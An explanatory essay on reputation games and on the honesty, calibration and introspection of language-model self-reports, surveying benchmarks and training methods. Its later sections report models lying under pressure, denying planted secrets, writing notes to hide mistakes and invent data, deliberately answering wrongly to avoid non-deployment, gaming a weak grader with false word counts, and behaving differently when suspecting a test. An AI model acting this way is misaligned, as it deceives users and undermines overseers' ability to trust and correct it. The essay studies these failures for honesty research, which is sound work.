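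If everyone judges sternly, everyone has a good tag after the first round and helps from then on. A player who refuses to help saves 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, so occasional defectors do badly.

### How cooperation and gossip collapse

Yet the arrangement is unstable. A person's payoff depends on what he does and the tag he carries, and the tags he gives others don't affect it. Someone who calls everyone good therefore does as well as an honest judge, so his habit can spread by chance. Once more than two thirds of the population judge this way, a person who refuses to help gets a bad tag less than one time in three. He then saves 1 by refusing and loses less than 1 on average, so defectors begin to take over.

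Cooperation can also decay after it has become universal. When everyone has a good tag, nobody has to decide how to treat someone with a bad one. People who would help anybody then behave just like those who would refuse to help the uncooperative, so they can become common by chance. As they do, the population slowly loses its defence against defectors, but the loss doesn't show because there are no defectors. Rich and Zollman's lenient parents spread in the same way.

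Odouard and Price's second model adds remedies for both problems. In each round, some people act as observers. An observer watches another person's behaviour, including the tag he gives, and replaces that person's own tag with a good one if the observer would have tagged in the same way, and a bad one otherwise. A person who withholds a tag also gets a bad one. Observers may have observers too. People occasionally make mistakes in helping and tagging, so there are always some bad tags, and a person who responds to them wrongly suffers for it.

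A false tag now has a price. Suppose people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, both in helping and in tagging. Odouard and Price's formulas then give these expected costs, with help costing 1 and worth 3:

| Share of people observing | Cost of giving a false tag | Net cost of refusing to help a good person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.81 | −0.19 |

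When more people observe, liars lose more by lying, but a person whose tag depends on his gossip gets no tag for his helpfulness in that round. If more than about 44 per cent of people observe, refusing to help becomes advantageous and cooperation collapses. Below that threshold, Odouard and Price prove that stern judges do strictly better than any rare alternative, as long as there are some observers and some mistakes. This is a stronger property than evolutionary stability. Cooperation also collapses if there are too many mistakes. If help were worth only 1.2 and 10 per cent of people observed, the combined error rate would have to stay below about 3 per cent.

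The proof starts from a population that consists almost entirely of stern judges. It doesn't show how such a population could arise. Huttegger and Zollman raised the same objection to work on the handicap principle. A population that used "good" and "bad" the other way round would be just as stable. Odouard and Price suggest that competition between groups could favour cooperative groups.

The observers stop the regress without a final honest judge because someone may be watching anyone, including an observer. This works only because observers see the events they judge. The gossip is therefore not really unverifiable, since somebody occasionally checks it, as with the claims in the calculation of how patient a sender must be. If observers had only other people's gossip to go on, the group could coordinate on uninformative tags, as reviewers can under peer prediction.

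Even with direct observation, observers in the model judge what people say by a shared standard rather than by sincerity. If someone sincerely thinks it right to help people with bad reputations and calls such a helper good, an observer will give the speaker a bad tag. Odouard and Price note a danger in moral gossip. A person with unusual standards also affects how others behave, because they act on his tags without knowing how he arrived at them.

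The model's most favourable assumption is that a gossip gains nothing from lying. Other people's reputations make no difference to him, so even a small chance of observation keeps him truthful. But a person can gain from lying if he wants a rival's job or has a friend who needs a good name. Suppose a false tag is worth 0.5 to him. If 10 per cent of people observe, he expects to lose only 0.24 and will lie, but if 30 per cent observe, he expects to lose 0.65 and will tell the truth. If the lie is worth more than about 0.8, any level of observation high enough to deter him would also make it unprofitable to help anyone.

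## What sincerity and calibration mean for an AI system's self-reports

A language model makes a self-report when it says how likely its answer is to be right, whether it ran the tests a programmer wanted, or why it refused a request. The model is the sender, and the user often has to act on the report before she can check it, as in the accept-or-refuse game. She may later find out that the answer was wrong, or see from a log whether the tests ran. But no log records what the model internally takes to be true, so she may never learn whether a claim about that was correct.

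However, researchers can test a model in ways they cannot test a broker. They can ask it the same question a thousand times with no memory of its earlier answers, train a copy of it to keep a secret, and inspect its internal activations while it answers. To interpret the results, they have to decide what "honest" means for a self-report, since people use the word for several different properties.

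### Five properties of a report

Suppose a model answers a set of factual questions and states the probability that each answer is right. Its reports can have five properties:

- Accuracy: the answers are right.
- Calibration: the stated probabilities agree with how often the stated events occur, so 70 per cent of the answers it calls 70 per cent likely are right.
- Informativeness: the reports change what a rational receiver believes.
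- Consistency: the model gives the same report when someone rephrases the question or asks again.
- Sincerity: what the model reports agrees with what it internally takes to be the case.

Any two of these can come apart, and four cases are enough to separate every pair.

| What the model does | What its reports have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| It says 70 per cent about every answer and is right on 70 per cent of them | Calibration, consistency | Informativeness (of the stated probabilities) |
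| It learned false answers from bad sources and always repeats them with 99 per cent confidence, which is its real estimate | Sincerity, consistency | Accuracy, calibration |
| It knows the answers to most yes-or-no questions and always says the opposite | Informativeness, consistency | Accuracy, sincerity |
| It is right on 95 per cent of questions and says 60 per cent about each answer | Accuracy | Calibration |

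If a model reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer, users cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones. A model that repeats what it learned from bad sources is sincerely reporting a false belief, so an error does not prove that it lied. If a model asserts something it believes is false, it is insincere even if the claim is true. A model that always says the opposite of what it believes resembles Sally with her reversed code, because anyone who knows the code can recover the answers.

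Game theorists call a sender "truthful" if he says what he believes, which is sincerity, but many AI researchers use the word to mean accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object in *The MASK Benchmark* that most tests of truthfulness measure what a model knows, so a model that knows more appears more honest. Developers also differ in how they use the word. According to the outside summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview defines truthfulness as asserting only what the model believes, and lists calibration separately.

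### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups the answers by stated probability, finds how far that probability is from the share of right answers in each group, and averages these gaps according to the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |stated probability in group b − share right in group b|

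Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to 60 answers and gets 48 of them right, which is 80 per cent. It assigns 50 per cent confidence to another 40 and gets 20 right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A low calibration error does not make a model's confidence useful. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model A gives 70 per cent confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90 per cent for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 per cent for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both have a calibration error of 0. If a user gains 1 by relying on a right answer and loses 4 by relying on a wrong one, she needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. She therefore never relies on model A, but she relies on model B's 60 confident answers and gains 54 − 4 × 6 = 30.

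The Brier score does distinguish the two models. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.21 and model B scores 0.15.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, like the payment rule in the peer prediction example. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right and the model reports r. Its expected loss is

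0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The expected loss is lowest at r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. It rises to 0.25 at a report of 0.5 or 0.9, and to 0.30 at a report of 1. If the loss were the absolute difference instead of its square, the expected loss would be 0.42 at a report of 0.7 and 0.30 at a report of 1, so the score would reward false certainty.

A proper scoring rule relies on two assumptions to encourage honest reports. The first is that the scorer eventually sees the outcome. This is easy to arrange for an answer to a mathematics problem, but the statement "I have no hidden goal" may never have an observable outcome. The second is that the reporter cares only about the score or, for a model, that training rewards nothing else. A system that also gains when users rely on it has a reason to overstate its confidence.

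Even when both assumptions hold, the rule elicits only the reporter's best estimate. If the model's estimate is 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 minimises its expected loss under that estimate but raises its expected loss under the true probability from 0.21 to 0.25. A bad Brier score is therefore not evidence of insincerity.

### How well models state their confidence

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recounts how Kadavath and colleagues measured models' confidence in their own answers in 2022. They used the probability that a model gave to words such as "True" when it checked an answer, as well as percentages that the model stated. Today's users mostly see only what the model writes.

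*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests these written probabilities on 15 models, using 200 unpublished questions and the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester. Several others were reasonably accurate but scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly states its chance of being right.

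This is possible because the Brier score punishes false certainty heavily. If each question had four options, someone who guessed and always said 25 per cent would score 0.19. A model that got 75 per cent of the answers right but was always certain would score 0.25. It knows far more than the guesser, but its stated confidence hides which answers are wrong. (The benchmark is small, so narrow differences between models mean little, and a single tester is a weak standard for human performance.)

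The confidence that small models state can be almost completely uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether their answers were right or wrong. A user who knows this should ignore the percentage, as she would ignore a sender who calls every proposal good.

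*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model trained on text learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. On this view, calibration has to come from outside the model. For example, someone could compare the model's past confidence with its results and adjust its later confidence figures to match.

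That explanation fits the overconfidence, but the model may still have better information about whether its answers are right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar looked for such information in models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A direction in these activations can correspond to a particular property. They found one direction that carried well-calibrated information about accuracy and another that went with the stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction.

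They then read the accuracy estimate from the first direction and altered the activations so that the stated confidence matched it. This reduced calibration error well below that of the models' ordinary statements. The improvement shows that the models contained useful information missing from their self-reports. The angle alone would be weaker evidence of this, because two signals can rise and fall together across questions even if they lie in different directions.

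If the internal estimate is what the model takes the probability to be, the model's stated confidence is insincere in the sense defined above. It isn't necessarily a lie, since nothing in these results suggests that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Although Miao and Ungar showed that an outside observer can extract an accuracy estimate from the activations, the model may not use that estimate when it answers, so the estimate may not count as what the model takes to be the case. Every test of sincerity needs something to stand in for the model's belief, and the choice of stand-in affects what the test can detect.

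### Answers with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues compare a model's statements in different situations, so they don't need to look inside it. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else accept it as true. Their benchmark, Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge (MASK), has 1,500 examples built around questions with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020.

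*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of example in the benchmark. Each example's prompt gives the model a reason to make a false claim, such as in a press statement or a grant proposal. In some, the model has private facts and instructions to tell the user something else. In others, it has to defend an earlier falsehood or continue a draft that contains one.

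The researchers also ask about the claim three times in neutral prompts, and for yes-or-no claims they add two questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answers. Whether its belief is correct affects only its accuracy score.

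Among models tested under pressure in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Developers have since replaced these models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60).

The honesty score on this benchmark is the percentage of examples without a lie, so an evasive answer counts as much as an honest one. No model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.4 therefore includes at least 27 points from examples where it evaded the question, refused or showed no consistent belief.

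Ren and colleagues checked their method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the resulting verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, using a prompt that removed the pressure. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. But these follow-up answers are also self-reports, so they can't expose a falsehood that the model would maintain whenever anyone asked.

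The main weakness of treating a model's neutral answers as its beliefs is that the test can mistake a lie for a false belief. If training has taught a model to deny something in every setting, its neutral answers will match its answers under pressure, and the test will not record a lie. The test can also record a lie where there is none, if the pressure prompt changes what the model takes to be true. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence. They do not test separately whether a model intends to deceive, because they build that intention into the scenarios, and they do not count misleading omissions.

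### Secrets that researchers have planted

A researcher who knows what a model is hiding doesn't have to rely on its neutral answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information but deny having it. The secret may be a word, an instruction or the user's gender. For example, a model might adapt its advice to a woman and then claim not to know the user's gender. A second model, the auditor, tries to discover the secret using various methods.

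Here a fact planted by the researchers stands in for a belief, and they can confirm that the model learned it by checking how it affects the model's other answers. They therefore know which denials are false and can measure how well a lie-detection method works. But planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, or hard to find for reasons that don't apply to other secrets. Training might also have taught the model to use the information and to deny it as two separate habits, without linking them as they would be linked in someone who deliberately hides a fact.

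*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies concealment that its researchers did not create. The Qwen3 models can produce correct answers to some politically sensitive questions but have learned to suppress them. The most effective ways to elicit these answers were writing the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, showing it examples of other answers first, and training it further on honesty. The best techniques also worked on larger models.

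Prompting a language model to classify answers as true or false detected lies almost as well as possible. Classifiers that used the models' activations gave comparable results with less computation, so their advantage in this case was efficiency rather than finding lies that other methods missed.

These experiments are closer to ordinary use than those with planted secrets, but the researchers could still recognise a lie because they knew the historical facts. Nobody has equivalent facts about a model's motives to check its claims against. The elicitation methods can also mislead, since writing the first words of a model's answer may lead it to make a claim it would not otherwise make.

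### Reading belief from activations

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, a researcher records the activations on statements already labelled, say as true or false, and finds a pattern that separates the two groups. The researcher then uses that pattern as a proxy for belief when the model says something new. If the probe classifies a statement as false while the model asserts it, the researcher has evidence that the model is insincere.

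A probe can fail by learning some other difference between the two groups. If most of the true statements in the training set are also widely accepted, the probe may learn to recognise popularity, and will then treat an unpopular truth as a lie. Even a probe that works on new examples shows only that the activations contain information related to truth. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a state can vary with something without being about it. Probes are therefore more convincing when researchers also change the activations and see the model's answers change as predicted, as Miao and Ungar did with stated confidence.

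### Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

Asking a model about itself makes sense only if its answer might depend on something the user couldn't find out just as well in another way. Philosophers call this source of knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that some philosophers instead think people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's. But if a model knows itself only in this way, an equally well-informed observer learns nothing new from its self-reports.

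Song and colleagues tested this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) using temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They asked four models to write a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judge which it had been. They also asked other models to judge from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the models had no advantage in judging their own temperature. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a correct self-report did not require access to the setting.

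In other experiments, models have had more of an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, which suggests that the first used information not in those records. It could have run through each situation internally and reported the result, without observing its own states. Such predictions may be enough for a user who wants to know how the model will behave.

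According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to classify cases by giving randomly chosen weights to different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge. But they may have learned facts about themselves during training and repeated them later, without observing how they were making a particular decision.

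Singh and colleagues show that such experiments can easily mislead. Ji-An and colleagues had calculated labels from a model's activations while it read short descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new ones fairly well, as if it could observe its own activations. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the text as it enters the model, before any processing. With the same number of examples, the classifiers did as well as the model or better.

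A further test used labels constructed from activations in a way that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This result removes the reason for thinking that the original success came from introspection. It does not prove that the model had no access to its activations, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples.

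A test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same weakness. The researchers asked models how strongly their own knowledge competed with a false claim in the prompt, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. Judged against the researchers' measurements of the strength of that knowledge, Llama 3-70B chose the right one of three categories 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48 per cent. Simple classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50 and 57 per cent. The text therefore contained enough information to do as well as the models without looking inside them. The comparison doesn't show that the classifiers were better learners, because they learned from more examples than the models did.

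### Reports of tampering

An experimenter can avoid clues in the text by changing a model's activations directly, as Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added the pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a Claude model's activations while it answered a simple question. The model sometimes detected the change and could describe it, for example as something loud or intense. Lindsey concluded that models can report accurately on their internal states, but do so unreliably and sometimes invent explanations.

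The model's report in this experiment depends on something that an observer of the text cannot see, but Singh and colleagues question what the model detects. Every trial was either normal or tampered with, so a model that detects only that something is unusual will give the same answers as one that detects tampering.

They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The four open models they tested often reported tampering in these trials too, even when told to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. (They could not repeat the original experiment because outsiders cannot access the Claude models' activations.) Lederman and Mahowald raise a related doubt, arguing that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the added concept.

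Singh and colleagues add a further condition for introspection in a strong sense: the model must represent its own state as a state of itself, not just react to it. They compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The program could detect tampering reliably without any inner observation, so accuracy cannot establish that a model introspects in this strong sense.

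That condition is too strict for someone deciding whether to believe a self-report. A smoke alarm doesn't represent its own state either, but people rightly respond to it if it sounds when there is smoke and stays quiet otherwise. The false reports of tampering matter more for this decision, because they mean a user cannot infer tampering from the report.

The same question arises about reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. People often read them as reports of how the model reached its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their traces. Because the researchers had planted the hints, they could tell that most of the explanations were incomplete. The survey describes the overall evidence for privileged access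 as mixed.

### Results from developers in 2026

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports mixed results from several honesty tests. In about 4,100 automated investigations, Mythos 5.1 invented the contents of files or requests and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. But on 904 examples from the MASK honesty test, it was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview.

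The results are compatible because the tests create different conditions. The investigations measure, among other things, how often the model misleads users without being told to. On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow instructions to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false but treated the requests as "low-harm". This is better evidence of insincerity than a mismatch between two answers, because the model stated the truth and then wrote the opposite. How much this matters depends on whether readers know that someone told the model to write the claim.

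Earlier results suggest that Claude models had improved on this measure. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a reposted news story, gives a figure of 92%, which appears to be the MASK score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 in the original study. The story's writers say they could not independently verify Anthropic's results. The decline with Mythos 5.1 shows that the improvement did not last. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less and was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but neither result measures honesty under pressure.

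Anthropic measured factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, a test that models answer without looking anything up. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, so at most 21.5 per cent of its answers were wrong. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its overall score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

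This test rewards a model for answering only when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent, because below that the expected score is negative. It does not measure whether the model can distinguish a 60 per cent chance of being right from a 95 per cent one. A user who loses four times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one would want the model to abstain much more often.

Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances. The model described them in mildly positive terms and gave very similar ratings each time. Its most frequent concern was whether its self-reports were valid, because it might be giving positive answers only as a result of training. The consistency of the ratings does not establish that they are accurate, since a model trained to keep a secret also gives consistent denials, and there is no outcome against which to check the ratings. The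 model's doubt about its answers is also a self-report that training may have produced.

The company tested whether the model could judge other instances of Claude fairly. It gave Mythos 5.1 transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and attributed them either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 rated the same transcript about 0.1 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude had produced it. The bias is small, but it was the first clear one since Opus 4.7, and it matters if developers use one copy of a model to check the honesty of another.

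Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. Expert teams who had worked with it on scientific problems found it very useful for reviewing literature, but the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. Nobody can mark a judgement of originality right or wrong like a multiple-choice answer, so calibration here is judged against the experts' opinion.

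According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new model also expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Ren and colleagues tried to keep MASK realistic because a model may respond differently if a lie cannot mislead anyone. A model that is more honest when it suspects a test could score high without being equally honest with its users, like Sobel's enemy, who tells the truth for eight rounds and lies in the ninth.

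## Training AI systems to report honestly

A developer can reward a language model for honest reports only if a grader can tell which reports are honest. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can check an arithmetic answer against a key, but it has no key for a claim such as "I have no hidden goal", and users most need honesty about things that nobody can check.

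During training, models can also learn to conceal things. The Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, reports that copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling their future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found such notes in about 2 per cent of the model's internal summaries.

### Rewards for stated confidence

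Honesty is easiest to reward when a model answers a question with a known answer and says how confident it is. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs the model nothing. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), report that ordinary training of this kind makes calibration worse. Their alternative subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the model earns

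c − (s − c)².

Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that combines the correctness of its answer with a Brier score for its stated confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That average is p², or 0.49 if p is 0.7, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. They found that this reward improved calibration.

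*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the method doesn't use the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model might do better by failing on purpose. With a 0.5 chance of being right, an honest model would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the Brier penalty, an honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is never below 0.

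In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), the model first gives its answer, and the reward then depends only on the confidence it states in that answer. This is meant to improve calibration without changing task performance. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the Brier penalty with the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

With these rewards, the grader only has to mark the answers and doesn't need to know what the model believes. The rewards don't cover claims with no answer key, such as a model's account of its motives.

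### Learning to admit planted mistakes

Developers can also plant the facts they want the model to report. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans* with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They prepared 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two short conversations from each. The model answers correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate all 770 conversations, including the mistakes. The method uses no reward or grader because the researchers already know which answers are false.

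They then tested the model on something quite different. They gave it a task, such as booking flights for conference visitors, and an extra instruction, such as using only American Airlines even though it was far more expensive. They told it to keep the extra instruction secret. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it when it had one, and made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of the cases without a secret. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed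 just as much when the researchers also gave it a harmless objective that it could confess to instead.

The fine-tuned model still carried out its secret instructions as often as before. It was also less obedient in general. When the developer's and user's instructions conflicted, it followed the developer's 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. This complicates the result, because confessing in these tests meant disobeying an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think the loss of obedience probably contributed but was not the main cause. The model also denied more when the questioning began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

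The secrets came from written instructions, and a model may be less able or less willing to describe a goal it acquired in training. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. Further training against confessing made these models admit the behaviours less often when questioned. So a high rate of confession in one experiment may not carry over to a model that has learned to conceal something in another way.

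### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that rewards a model for reporting its own misconduct. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

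OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports a trial with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, it would have failed to confess 11 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

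The reward model scores the confession on whether it is complete and well supported by evidence, without certain information about what the model did. According to OpenAI, this works because a true account is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge therefore became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

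*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from a newer version. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Training had the opposite effect in one test, in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent and deliberately answered some questions wrongly. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. One would expect a graded confession to be weakest here, because a judge can see a wrong answer more easily than the reason for it.

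*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest reporter from the main model by putting it in an adapter, a set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves. Li and colleagues tried another kind of separation by having their fine-tuned model answer questions about work done by the original GPT-4.1. This setup detected hidden objectives almost as well as before but revealed fewer details, and the harmless decoys misled the questioners more often.

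| Method | What the developer rewards or teaches | Who or what judges the report |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rewards | Right answers, with confidence that matches how often they are right | An answer key and a scoring rule |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Imitation of true admissions | The researchers, who planted the errors |
| Confessions | A complete and accurate account of the model's conduct | A separate reward model without certain knowledge |

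### From checked reports to unchecked ones

All three methods train a model on reports that someone or something can judge. The argument that honesty will extend to other reports has three premises:

1. Training rewards honest reports wherever a grader checks them.
2. The system cannot tell checked cases from unchecked ones.
3. A system that cannot tell two cases apart reports in the same way in both.

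It follows that the system will report honestly where nobody checks.

If the system weighs consequences, the penalty must also be large enough. Suppose that a false report gains it g when nobody checks and loses it L when a grader does, compared with telling the truth, and that the chance of a check is q. It expects to gain (1 − q)g and to lose qL by lying, so honesty pays when

qL ≥ (1 − q)g.

If a grader checks one report in ten and g is 1, L must be at least 9.

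| Chance of a check (q) | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay, if g = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0 | no penalty is enough |

This audit condition resembles the calculation for a sender whose lies may be discovered in a repeated game, except that the developer chooses the penalty, whereas the most a liar could lose in that game was the value of being trusted in future. The developer can also reduce g, as the confession method does. During training, a false confession cannot raise the reward for the main answer, so the model has less to gain from one. But a system with a goal of avoiding retraining, or with some goal to keep pursuing after its release, could still gain from concealment.

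### What happens when one answer goes unchecked

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes closest to testing the audit condition experimentally. In one of its settings, a model reads a short computer program and says either that the program is correct or that it has a bug. A bug report must include an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test. The model receives a reward of b whenever it says "correct", without any check, and r for a bug report that the checker accepts.

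When a program has a bug, a model that bluffs by calling it "correct" always earns a reward of b. A model that reports the bug earns r only if it finds an input that exposes the bug, which it does with probability p. The model should therefore stay honest through training when pr is greater than b. If p = 0.735, r must be more than about 1.36 times b.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this comparison in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run in which pr exceeded b. Just below that threshold, the outcome depended on more than the initial expected reward. With pr/b at 0.95 on the logic puzzles, all four models trained with a real checker became less honest and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. Four others were rewarded for honest answers at random, with the same initial average, and honesty collapsed in all of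 them. A real checker gives more reward as the model's evidence improves, so honest answers can become the better-rewarded choice before the model has stopped giving them.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also caused errors. When pr was three times b, both programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who raises rewards and penalties to satisfy the audit condition may therefore get false admissions.

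False admissions can also look convincing. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted misbehaviour gave a specific, sinister-sounding "confession", but its details came largely from the question it was asked.

### Graders that make mistakes

The audit condition assumes a grader who is always right. Suppose she misses one false report in five and wrongly marks one true report in ten as false. With q = 0.1 and g = 1, a lying system escapes the penalty 92 per cent of the time and incurs it the other 8 per cent. An honest system incurs it 1 per cent of the time. Honesty is then the better choice only if 0.92 ≤ 0.07L, so L has to be at least 13.1 instead of 9. At that level, an honest system loses an average of 0.13 per report. If the grader penalised true reports as often as false ones, no penalty would make honesty the better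 choice.

Barak and colleagues argue that a confession judge can work even if it is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of passing by cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. The model must then report what it did. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, but the model can prove its cheating more often than that, confessing has the higher expected reward. Proof may be easy because the model can point to the trick it used, and checking that one claim is easier for the judge than searching the whole answer for faults.

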